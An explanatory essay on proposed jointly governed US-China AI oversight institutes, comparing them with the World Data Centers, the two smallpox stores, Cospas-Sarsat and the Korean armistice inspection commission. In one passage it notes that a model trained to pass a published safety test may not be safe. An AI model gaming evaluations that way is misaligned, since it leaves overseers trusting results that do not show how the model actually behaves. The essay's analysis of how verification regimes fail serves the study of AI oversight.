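# Jointly governed AI oversight institutes in rival states: precedents and feasibility

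## What twin institutes would be

Twin AI oversight institutes would let two rival states, in practice the United States and China, check each other's most advanced AI systems. Each state would host one institute. The institutes would share a mandate and methods, and a single board on which both states hold equal power would run them. As of early December 2026, no such pair appears to exist, and no published proposal seems to call for exactly this arrangement, though several come close in some respects.

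Twin institutes are attractive because a government that fears its rival will cut corners on safety has a reason to cut corners too. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post about one plan for joint regulation, describes the benefit as time for both countries to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term for AI. Neither comes with any enforcement or verification (one party checking that another keeps an agreed rule), as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build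 Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. On 19 November the two sides still had to settle the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The leaders also agreed orally in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

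The two governments already have a joint board, the Board of Trade, which they set up after their May 2026 summit. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A consultant told the same paper that farm trade is an easier subject than AI or chip controls, which seems right. *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, by Triolo and Qian, recommends a bilateral board for technology as well. But managing competition is different from inspecting AI developers, and understanding what inspection involves requires knowing roughly how developers make a model.

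### How developers make a frontier model, and where an overseer could stand

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists mainly of its model weights, a huge set of numbers that start out more or less random. In training, which lasts months, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly run text and other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4, ten thousand times as much.

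Training yields a base model. Developers then fine-tune it, training it more briefly on chosen examples so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests or suits a particular market. Testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, such as help with a cyber attack, and how it behaves. The company then releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, while others publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough chips run and alter the model. Because the weights are a computer file, anyone who copies the file has the model.

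Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, works through four points on this line where a regulator could stand:

- Before a run, the developer gives notice. Later the rules could demand a risk assessment or a "safety case" (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe), and eventually prior approval, as regulators already require for rocket launches.
- The regulator checks how well the company guards its weights and its training process against thieves and saboteurs.
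- At large data centres, auditors collect anonymised reports of how the chips are being used, and perhaps inspect the chips themselves, to catch a run that nobody declared.
- Between testing and release, independent testers examine the model, and the regulator can demand more tests or fixes before it goes out.

The last of these is the easiest to picture and probably the weakest on its own, because by then the model could have been stolen and the company's own staff may have used it for months. Belfield looks at compute partly because of timing too. Governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even after release, so they use the size of the training run as a proxy for risk. The usual threshold when he wrote was 10²⁶ FLOP.

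His scheme extended American reporting rules of 2024. Two years later, Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The American institute could not simply rely on existing federal law for its powers, so it would need new ones.

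### The terms, and one plain design

Twin institutes are both mirrored and jointly governed. Two institutes are mirrored when two states set them up in matching form, though they may still answer to separate authorities. Joint governance means control by a board on which the rival states hold equal power, and such a board could also run a single institute.

The institutes would also be in rival states, each subject to its host's laws, police and border controls. The two states compete for military and economic advantage, and neither can assume the other is honest. Cooperation between friendly regulators is a poor guide here, because they can usually trust what they tell each other.

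Oversight here means checking what AI developers do against an agreed rule, with a right to see whatever the rule concerns and a duty to report the result to people who can act on it. It requires more access than research, because a scientist can work for years on published material, but an overseer limited to that material could check very little. It also differs from advice, which governments are free to ignore, and from joint development, in which the two states build AI systems together. An institute that took part in joint development would be checking its own work.

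In its plainest form the design has these parts:

- one institute near Washington for developers and data centres in the United States, and one near Beijing for those in China;
- one board of four, with two seats for each state;
- mixed staff at both sites, so that Chinese nationals work at the American institute and Americans at the Chinese one;
- one written mandate, and one set of test methods that both institutes apply.

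Suppose an American company is about to release a new model. The institute near Washington runs the agreed evaluation with staff from both countries and sends the result to the board. When a Chinese company reaches the same stage, the institute near Beijing follows the same procedure with the same test. Each government then has findings about its rival's models from an evaluation its own nationals helped run, and it knows how far to trust the test because its own companies' models take it too. In exchange, it has to let the rival's nationals work close to some of the most valuable files in its economy.

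Much of the design remains open. Neither state can outvote the other on a board of four, and a two–two split blocks any decision unless the founding agreement says how to resolve it. The board might have the power to hold back a release, or only to report. The staff might handle the model's weights, or only send it questions and record the answers. Someone could favour one version of twin institutes and think another reckless.

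### Four other arrangements

A single institute in a third country would be simpler to run. Neither rival would be the host state (the state on whose territory an institute stands), and there would be only one staff to train and one laboratory to hold to a consistent standard. But the data centres and unreleased models would still be in the United States and China. Inspectors would need permission from the governments they were checking to visit them, or would have to wait for companies to send material abroad.

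Two national bodies that exchange information would require far less of everyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel", in which each side strengthens its own safety work and the two share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also favours a regular exchange over a negotiation in which the sides trade concessions. Red lines and limits on release might follow, but only after trust has gradually built up.

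Even an exchange needs a competent agency in each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise follow-through, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". The United States has a testing body in its Commerce Department. In May 2026 it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); by October it had a new name that included "superintelligence" and the acronym CAISSI, according to Lee and Hedlin. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Lee and Hedlin nonetheless see no specialised, central Chinese body equivalent to the American one. Under this arrangement, each government learns only what the other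 decides to tell it, however good the agencies are.

The world has drifted into roughly this arrangement, with competing bodies in each bloc. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Chinese institutions launched their own network three months later. By December 2025 the international network had dropped "safety" from its name, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Separate bodies have the advantage that allies can share sensitive methods with each other. But no government helps produce the findings about its rival's models, and the two sides may end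 up with tests whose results nobody can compare.

The last alternative is a global agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sketches one for AI. States would negotiate safety standards, and the agency would certify compliance with the help of hardware built into chips and conduct audits when compliance was disputed. A state that kept breaking the rules would lose its certificate. Serious cases would go to an enforcement body, much as the IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Unlike twin institutes, a global agency gives a say to smaller countries, which the models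 would also affect. Two states may find it easier to reach an agreement, but they would have nobody to break a tie.

### The nearest proposals

Belfield compares four institutions that could build on each other. The first is domestic regulation, as described above. The second is an International AI Agency, which would harmonise and monitor the domestic regimes. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would let only compliant countries import the best AI chips. The fourth is a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies that would carry out frontier training runs. Access to chips is the main incentive throughout, and it would have much less influence on countries that can make their own than on those that must import them. None of the four would give rival states equal control. The agency would grow out of cooperation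 between allies, and the partnership would seek agreements with adversaries only in the last of its five phases.

OpenAI has suggested a global AI governance body that would include China from the start. In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, its vice president Chris Lehane said that the company would support such a body under United States leadership, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA and said it could be built by connecting CAISI with safety institutes in other countries. American leadership would be incompatible with an equal board. Lehane also said that OpenAI wanted government researchers to evaluate leading models in a classified setting, and it is hard to see how Chinese staff could take part in that. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide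 governance of AI.

Anthony De Luca-Baratta comes closer on equality. In The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* he proposes an International AI Safety Institute that the two countries would fund jointly, modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a Cold War research centre. It would study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He argues that this requires little trust, because most alignment research is already published in journals, so spies would have little to steal. That is a fair argument for a research institute, but it does not apply to an overseer, whose job is to examine what a company has not published. De Luca-Baratta also wants later treaties to set common standards for testing and auditing, but he does not say who would do the checking.

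Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China build frontier AI together. They argue that because copying a model costs almost nothing, the leader could end the race at any moment by giving its model to the laggard. But the laggard might not trust the offer, because the leader could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib would instead merge a top laboratory from each country and give the joint lab enough money, talent and chips to stay the best in the world. It would produce one base model and fine-tune it into American and Chinese versions, and the two states would split the computing power for running them roughly equally.

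The reassurance holds only while the joint laboratory is ahead. The scheme would give neither government a way to confirm that its rival isn't secretly running a better project, which is the worry that prompted the proposal. A joint laboratory would therefore seem to need an overseer too.

The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040*, a long scenario from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the earlier forecast *AI 2027*. The group offers its "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, an unofficial digest, outlines the steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training runs stop for a time. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation. Companies disclose their algorithms and give access to their models but do not publish the weights. To deter defection, China puts its new data centres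 in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces can easily reach them, although the owner would destroy its machines rather than lose them.

Plan A gives little detail on how the two governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by an outside reader, cites an episode in which Chinese regulators think a new training technique is fine and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until one gives way. One of the scenario's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better idea, but still thought the loose version was a significant improvement on the present.

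One reader of the group's announcement suggested something close to mixed staffing, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American AI laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The reply was that if anyone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it secretly. How far this objection counts against twin institutes depends on whether their staff learn how a model works or only how it scored.

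The critic doubts that the decision procedure was left out by accident, because any rule that suits Washington will tend not to suit Beijing, and neither will want to give a third country the deciding vote. A board with two seats for each state is a decision procedure of sorts, but if it split two–two, the states would still have to agree on how to break the tie.

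## Matching institutions on both sides: data centres, smallpox stores and rescue satellites

Matching institutions might do some good even if the two states never set up a joint board, and the states would avoid having to argue about how to break ties on one. Rival states have built matching institutions several times since the 1950s, for different reasons. Some kept full copies of the same records in separate data centres, so that no single disaster or government could cause their loss. The United States and Russia each keep a store of smallpox virus under the same rules. In the rescue satellite system Cospas-Sarsat, the Soviet Union and three Western states each built part of a network that works better as a whole.

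### Full copies: the World Data Centers

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists around the world took coordinated measurements of things like earthquakes, magnetic storms and the sun. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, set up the World Data Centers to store the results. There were initially 27, according to the online magazine eomag. "Centre A" was a group of centres in the United States, divided by discipline. Centre B was its counterpart in the Soviet Union, and centre C covered Europe and Asia. National academies ran the centres at their own expense, and a common guide listed the measurements that each discipline should deposit.

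Until then, observatories had exchanged data largely by publishing their readings in annual books, and they had no convenient way to copy the originals, according to *World Data Center System*, the International Council for Science's official guide to the network. The new centres collected data sheets from the observing stations, copied them, often onto microfilm, and supplied the copies to each other and to scientists who asked.

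*The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System* (2010), which draws on archival research, gives two reasons for keeping several sets of the data. If a catastrophe destroyed one set, a real concern in 1957, copies on other continents would survive. Researchers and students would also have more than one place to go. The designers wanted scientists to have full and open access, as long as the people who had made the measurements could still publish their own results.

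Governments had less generous reasons to take part. The historian Aronova describes how nuclear secrecy spread after the Second World War to neighbouring fields such as geophysics. Geophysical data had great military value, and the United States and the Soviet Union held most of it. She argues that it became an "exchange currency" between them, and that the centres' main purpose was therefore to accumulate it. This motive was compatible with the designers' ideals, because a government that regards its data as currency will still share some if it gets enough in return.

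The arrangement had no inspectors and deposit was voluntary, so a centre could notice that a station's readings were missing but could not go and collect them. The Soviet Union published Sputnik's radio frequencies, which amateurs could tune in to anyway, but American scientists complained that it was slow to share its satellites' measurements. Faking data would have been harder than withholding it. Large earthquakes and magnetic storms register on instruments all over the world, so invented readings would soon conflict with those from neighbouring stations.

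The centres outlived the Soviet Union, and China later added centres of its own. The system ended because the international council decided in 2008 to fold it into a new World Data System, long after better ways of copying data had replaced microfilm. The data had military uses, but the states deposited only what they were willing to let the rival read, and little of it had commercial value. These two facts probably explain much of why the system lasted so long.

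### Matched custody: the two stores of smallpox virus

Smallpox was still endemic in 33 countries in 1967, according to Moss and Smith's *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (2021). By December 1979 an international commission had concluded that it was gone. A campaign to consolidate stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, reduced the number of laboratories holding it from 76 to six by May 1980, according to the medical article *Smallpox*. The only two laboratories now known to have it are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state virology centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk.

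The two stores answer to their own governments, but the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, sets common rules for both. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) lists the main ones:

- Scientists may work with live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two stores, and only with WHO's prior permission.
- Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce live virus from its DNA.
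- No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

WHO cannot enforce these rules itself. It issues them as recommendations and intends member states to write them into their own biosafety guidelines or laws.

Scientists who want to use live virus must submit a proposal to WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research and receive WHO's official approval before they begin, as *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?* explains. The committee dates from 1999 and has members from every WHO region, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Both stores also report to it on their collections. In 2018 the committee assessed ten projects, all of which WHO's secretariat approved. In October 2023 it assessed twelve, according to WHO's *根除天花* (2024), the Chinese text of a report to its Executive Board.

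This research shows a limit of duplication. In 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. The committee then wanted a second drug that worked differently, presumably in case the virus became resistant to the first. Russia approved its own drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022, but committee members noted that it worked similarly to tecovirimat, so the world still lacked a real alternative.

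### What smallpox inspectors see

A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, also requires WHO to inspect both stores every two years. In 2019 WHO used the same international team for both sites. The report on the May 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO (2018), describes the procedure in detail.

The team spent one full day of the five-day visit inspecting the high-containment laboratory, its mechanical systems, the long-term store and an isolation hospital for exposed staff. CDC allowed two team members into the restricted area that holds the long-term specimens. For the rest of the visit, the team heard presentations, questioned staff, and read logbooks, floor plans, minutes and accident reports. They also examined the inventory of virus samples, which American federal regulators verify once a year.

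The inspectors never saw anybody work with the virus. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that visits usually follow a maintenance shutdown and decontamination, because inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach while live virus is in use. The 2017 team instead chose a recorded transfer of material from the logs and watched the security footage of it. This was a clever check because CDC could not know in advance which transfer the team would pick, but it works only for as long as CDC keeps the footage.

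The team graded its findings on a scale that both stores had accepted beforehand. Priority 1 means an improvement is advisable, priority 2 that the laboratory must act in good time, and priority 3 that it must act immediately. Atlanta had no priority 3 findings. Its priority 2 findings included training records that the trainer had not consistently signed and filters missing from the regular maintenance programme. The team also asked for a document showing how the hospital validated its fumigation, but did not receive it. WHO requested a plan for fixing the problems within 30 days, but CDC remained responsible for safety.

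Two representatives of VECTOR observed the inspection, which WHO says was to share good practice and ensure "parity and impartiality". They were excluded from the team's closed discussions and from the session in which it presented its results to CDC. Russian staff could therefore see that Atlanta got the same treatment as Koltsovo, but they had no say in the findings. They could read the findings later, because WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive scientific and security details.

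All of this concerns places that the two governments have declared. In June 2014, 16 vials turned up in an American facility that was not an authorised store. Six of them contained live smallpox virus, including one previously unknown strain, according to WHO. The vials went to the authorised store in Atlanta for testing, and staff then destroyed them in front of WHO personnel and other witnesses. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* identifies the facility as the National Institutes of Health, the main American medical research agency, and says the vials were more than 60 years old. Nobody seems to have been hiding them. Five years of careful inspections in Atlanta would not have found them, and a deliberately hidden store would be even harder to find.

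### Why both stores still exist

The two stores were supposed to be temporary, but the Assembly has kept postponing their destruction:

- In 1996 it adopted an expert committee's recommendation to destroy all the stocks, with destruction scheduled for 1999, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*.
- In 1999 it let both sites keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records.
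- In 2002 it allowed "further, temporary, retention" with no end date. A new date would follow when research results allowed consensus on one, according to the text held by the National Library of Medicine.
- In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should go, and again left the date to a future consensus.
- In 2024 it endorsed keeping them. The next review is due in 2029, or sooner if needed.

There are serious arguments for both keeping and destroying the official smallpox stocks. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* gives two arguments for destroying them. If Russia and the United States keep smallpox, other states or terrorists could use this as an excuse to develop biological weapons. And if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case had been caused deliberately. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a forgotten vial could also start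 an outbreak by accident.

*Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, by contrast, calls destroying the official smallpox stocks pointless, because nobody can be sure that they are the only ones and laboratories could now make the virus from scratch. By 2016 scientists had synthesised horsepox, a related virus. But if smallpox is so easy to recreate, there is also less reason to keep the old samples.

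The advisory committee's view has moved towards keeping the virus. In 2018 a majority thought vaccine research no longer needed live virus beyond the studies already approved. Members were divided about diagnostic tests, and a majority still wanted live virus for drug research. By October 2023 the committee had concluded that access to live virus remained essential for the work it recommended. Its reasons included the global mpox outbreak and falling immunity to smallpox.

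The politics also favour delay. When destruction has to wait for a consensus, the two states that hold the virus can postpone it just by keeping the debate going. Neither would want to destroy its stock first. Matched custody seems to prevent either side from having an advantage without doing much to remove the danger.

### Inspections through two political breaks

WHO's list shows eight inspections in Atlanta and seven at VECTOR since 2009. The longest gap was at VECTOR and lasted more than four and a half years, from early 2019 to October 2023. Atlanta had a three-year gap, from May 2019 to May 2022. (The 2024 report to the Executive Board dates the second of these Atlanta visits to May 2023.) The COVID-19 pandemic probably accounts for much of both gaps, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have lengthened the one at VECTOR. But inspections resumed at both sites, and inspectors visited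 VECTOR again in November 2025.

The United States tested the system in a different way when it completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. By then it had stopped funding WHO and pulled out its staff, and it planned to deal with WHO only as far as withdrawal required, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Three months later, WHO inspectors spent a week at the CDC store. WHO (2026) reports sustained compliance with international standards and no problem that needed immediate correction, and again asks for an action plan.

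The United States accepted a WHO inspection after leaving the organisation, which is more than the terms of its departure suggested it would do. But one visit is limited evidence, and CDC may simply find that the inspections cost little and reassure other countries. The research side may be less secure. The latest committee report on WHO's page covers a meeting in November 2024, although the committee is supposed to report every year.

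In its statement on the US withdrawal from WHO, CDC accuses the organization of failing to show that it was independent of its members' political influence, and of praising China's response to COVID-19 despite evidence that China had suppressed information. CDC also complains that China refused to provide information about the activities and biosafety of laboratories in Wuhan. WHO's standing mandate to inspect two smallpox stores gave it no right to see anything in Wuhan. The complaint about influence would be harder for twin institutes to answer, because China would openly hold half the seats on their board.

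Secrecy has caused relatively little trouble at the smallpox stores. The virus has military significance, but anyone can look up its genetic sequence, and the committee has recommended that the stores publish the sequences of their remaining samples. An inspector who reads a freezer log learns almost nothing useful to a competitor.

### Two halves of one system: Cospas-Sarsat

Cospas-Sarsat uses satellites to find people in distress. When a ship's crew switches on a radio beacon, a satellite relays the signal to a ground station, which locates the beacon and alerts the rescue services. The Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and France began planning the system in the 1970s. Cospas was the Soviet half and Sarsat the Western one. The partners signed an agreement in 1979, the year Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union launched its first satellite for the system in 1982.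 That September the satellite picked up a beacon from a light aircraft that had crashed in British Columbia, and rescuers reached three survivors.

The partners agreed on a common signal but built their satellites separately. A modern beacon transmits at 406 megahertz in a published digital format that includes the beacon's identity, and manufacturers must have each model tested against the specification before they sell it. Both sides' instruments had to receive the beacons and send the data down in a compatible form, but each side controlled the rest of its own spacecraft. The Soviet instruments flew on navigation satellites and the Western ones on American weather satellites, and neither side had to open its satellites to the other.

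This also made checking easy. Each side's ground stations could receive data from the other side's satellites, so a faulty or missing instrument would show up quickly. Anyone with a test beacon could check whether the system detected it. Neither side had much reason to cheat, because degrading its half would gain it nothing and would endanger its own sailors and pilots along with everyone else's.

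A permanent agreement in 1988 set up a council that has one representative from each of the four states and decides unanimously. More than 40 countries and organisations now take part in the wider programme, which has helped rescue more than 50,000 people since 1982. Russia took over the Soviet role, and cooperation appears to have continued through the war in Ukraine, when many other space projects between Russia and the West broke down. More satellites mean a shorter wait for one to pass overhead, so a partner that left would lose coverage from the others. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow depend on each other even more directly, since a message line needs an office at both ends.

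### CERN and Dubna, which had no common board

The physics laboratories CERN and Dubna are an example of rival blocs building separate institutions without joint oversight. Twelve European states founded CERN near Geneva in 1954. Two years later the Soviet Union and ten other socialist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. Each had its own council, budget and accelerators. They exchanged scientists and ran joint summer schools, but neither could direct or inspect the other.

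For particle physics this worked well enough. Both laboratories published, and a physicist who doubted a result could try to reproduce it. It worked less well when an experiment was hard to repeat. From the 1960s, Dubna and an American laboratory at Berkeley both claimed to have been the first to make certain very heavy elements, and each found fault with the other's evidence. The international unions of chemists and physicists eventually appointed a joint group to judge the claims, and the last of the elements' names were settled only in 1997. That dispute was only about credit, but two AI institutes with separate methods could disagree in much the same way about whether a model was dangerous, and they would have weeks rather than decades to resolve it.

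Separate laboratories survive a political rupture because each can carry on without the other. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia and let the agreement lapse in November 2024. It kept its agreement with the Dubna institute, which is formally an international organisation, although Poland and the Czech Republic had left the institute. The rupture damaged contact between the two sides, and such contact would be the main purpose of pairing two oversight institutes.

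### What carries over to AI

The data centres' practice of keeping duplicate records is the easiest to borrow. Both AI institutes could hold a full copy of every evaluation result, along with the exact test and settings that produced it, so that neither host could quietly change or hide an awkward finding. This would cost very little and would not require a joint board. But copying the model weights as well would be a mistake because, unlike duplicating a magnetic record, which harms nobody, it would give the rival the model.

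A false AI record would also be harder to detect than a false earthquake reading, which the other country could check against its own instruments. If one institute reported that a model had failed to help with a cyber attack, the other would need some way to repeat the test to check the result, for example by sending its own questions to the model without moving the weights.

The smallpox stores are closer to the purpose of twin institutes, since they involve two rivals, a shared danger and the same inspection at both sites. But virus samples are very different from AI models. There are only two authorised stores, and an inspector can compare the samples in a freezer with a list. Frontier models belong to several competing companies, and a thief can copy one while leaving the original in place. Inspectors can sensibly check a laboratory's pipes and filters during a shutdown, but much of what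 an AI overseer wants to know is visible only while the machines are running. Visiting every two years would also miss entire generations of models.

Guarding the two smallpox stores made more sense when the virus could only come from an existing sample. Laboratories could now build it from published information, so WHO has to worry about who can make the virus as well as who has it. Twin AI institutes that watched only today's leading companies would face the same problem once others could train equally dangerous models.

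Cospas-Sarsat suggests that rivals should agree only on what their institutions need to work together, which for AI might be a common format for test results or incident reports. A complete public standard is riskier for AI evaluations than for beacons, because a model trained to pass a published safety test may not be safe, whereas a beacon designed to pass its published test will work well. The institutes would have to share at least some of their test questions with each other while keeping them from the companies, and each government would have to trust the other not to leak them to its own developers.

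In none of these pairs did two rivals inspect each other under a board of their own. The data centres had no inspections, the satellites hardly needed any, and WHO inspects the smallpox stores while the rival's staff observe. Without an outside body like WHO, the Chinese and American members of the board would have to agree on the verdict themselves. The Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency comes closer, because its inspectors from each country check the other's plants, although the IAEA inspects them too.

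## Equal control of a board, and how deadlock is avoided

The board of the Brazilian-Argentine agency has four seats, two for each country. The commission that supervised the Korean armistice of 1953 also had four member countries, two chosen by each side. The Brazilian-Argentine agency has run inspections for more than thirty years, whereas the Korean commission had to stop its inspections after less than three. Brazil and Argentina's much better relations explain a good deal of the difference, but they also left far less to a vote.

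### Why equal seats give each side a veto

Rivals want equal seats because each expects the other to exploit a majority. The Korean armistice, *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953), treats the two sides equally almost throughout. The two sides were the United Nations Command, led by the United States, and the armies of North Korea and China. Their joint Military Armistice Commission had five officers from each side and no chairman. They split its costs equally and kept its records in English, Korean and Chinese. One of the joint Red Cross teams that helped hand over prisoners had a chairman from each side on alternate days.

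The drawback of equal control is that neither side can act alone. This is also true of the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from India and one from Pakistan. If a board has four members, two from each state, and needs three votes to act, either state can block an inspection of itself as long as its members vote as their government tells them to.

Suppose a state knows which of its own sites break the rules. It consents to 90% of requests to inspect sites that follow the rules, and refuses the rest because inspections are a nuisance. It also consents to 10% of requests to inspect sites that break them, because refusing them all would look suspicious. Even excellent inspectors would then reach only a tenth of the breaches.

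The official record would look much better than that. If there were 100 sites, ten of them in breach, and one request to visit each, the state would admit inspectors to 81 of the 90 clean sites and, on average, one of the other ten. Of those 82 inspections, 81 would find nothing. The refusals would be more informative, because half of the 18 refused sites would be in breach. But a refusal wouldn't prove that any particular site was in breach, and the state could make refusals less informative by also turning down more requests to visit clean sites.

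Now suppose the rival has a fixed quota of 18 visits a year, which it can use without a vote. Even if it picks sites at random, it does better with far fewer inspections:

| 100 sites, ten in breach | By consent | Quota of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections carried out | 82 | 18 |
| Breaches found, on average | 1 | 1.8 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 65% | 88% |

This assumes that inspectors recognise a breach when they visit one. It also assumes that they pick sites at random, which is pessimistic because a government with satellite photographs and informants can aim its visits. Random visits do better than requiring consent in this example only if the quota covers more than a tenth of the sites. With 1,000 sites, 18 visits would reach fewer than 2% of the breaches.

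### Korea: a right to ask

The armistice barred both sides from building up their forces in Korea. They could replace soldiers and worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition one for one, but only through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to monitor compliance. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were neutral only in that their troops had not fought in the war. Ten inspection teams were to be stationed at the ports, with ten mobile teams in reserve.

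Each side had the right to request inspections, but this right was worth little because the rival's friends on the four-member neutral commission could vote against them. Either side's senior officer could ask the commission to investigate a reported breach anywhere outside the demilitarised zone, and the commission was supposed to do so without delay. Neither side could use more than half of the mobile teams at once. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, told Parliament in May 1954 that a vote of two against two on the commission "prevents any action at all", according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

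The same armistice had a better rule for the demilitarised zone, where either side's senior officer could send joint observer teams to investigate without anyone's approval, as long as he used no more than half of the available teams.

Lloyd listed three ways the Communist side obstructed the commission. Its members could refuse to send a team, the authorities in the North could limit what the team saw, and the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors could then refuse to agree on a report. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) recounts a dispute over an airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border, that involved all three.

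On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for a team to visit Uiju, where it believed North Korea had brought in fighter jets hidden in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused to send one, and later complained about a formal mistake in the request. When a team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area. It found no crates, although Lloyd said it saw many new combat aircraft. The North Koreans claimed the aircraft had been there since before the armistice, but would not produce the log books that might have settled the matter. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss refused to sign, so there was no joint report.

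The armistice terms made such a split more damaging than it had to be. An inspector could file a separate report, but it counted as "informational only". The Military Armistice Commission also had to wait for the neutral commission's evaluation before it could take final action on a team's report. A tie could therefore prevent an inspection or, if the inspection went ahead, prevent anyone from acting on it.

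The routine checks at the ports needed no vote, but they did not work in the North either. The authorities there wanted two hours' notice and withheld original documents. At Manpo, inspectors checked about four trains a week, and their findings always matched North Korea's declared figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the railway stations at Sinuiju and saw boxes of apples and some scrap. According to Hansard, by the end of February 1954 the UN Command had reported bringing 2,434 combat aircraft into Korea and taking 2,838 out, while the Communist side had reported moving none in or out.

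Grafström thought that effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. Like the smallpox inspectors, the port teams saw only declared places, so a state could smuggle in fighter jets through an undeclared port. Jonsson cites a former adviser to the UN Command who says there was strong evidence that North Korea did this.

There was obstruction on both sides. The commission's first failure to agree on a report followed a request from North Korea and China, which accused the UN Command of obstructing North Korean Red Cross workers at prison camps in the South. From April 1954, the teams in the South faced restrictions much like those in the North. They saw no original documents and had to apply before inspecting troop rotations. A state that lets inspectors in while its rival keeps them out will eventually question whether to keep doing so.

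The commission could agree when its own position was at stake. In August 1955 South Korea gave the inspection teams an ultimatum to leave the country, and all four members voted to reject it, according to Papers Past's *South Korean Ultimatum*. The members found it much harder to agree on what they had seen.

### How port inspection ended

Sweden and Switzerland tried to negotiate a smaller operation. In August 1955 the UN Command agreed to cut the fixed teams from five to three on each side. Two months later the Swiss and Swedes proposed withdrawing the remaining teams to the demilitarised zone, but the Communist side offered only to cut them to one on each side, according to an American record of a meeting with allies on 4 May 1956 (Department of State, 1956). At that meeting, American officials announced they intended to suspend inspection in the South for as long as the other side remained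 in default. They compared this to the relief a party can seek when the other breaks a contract.

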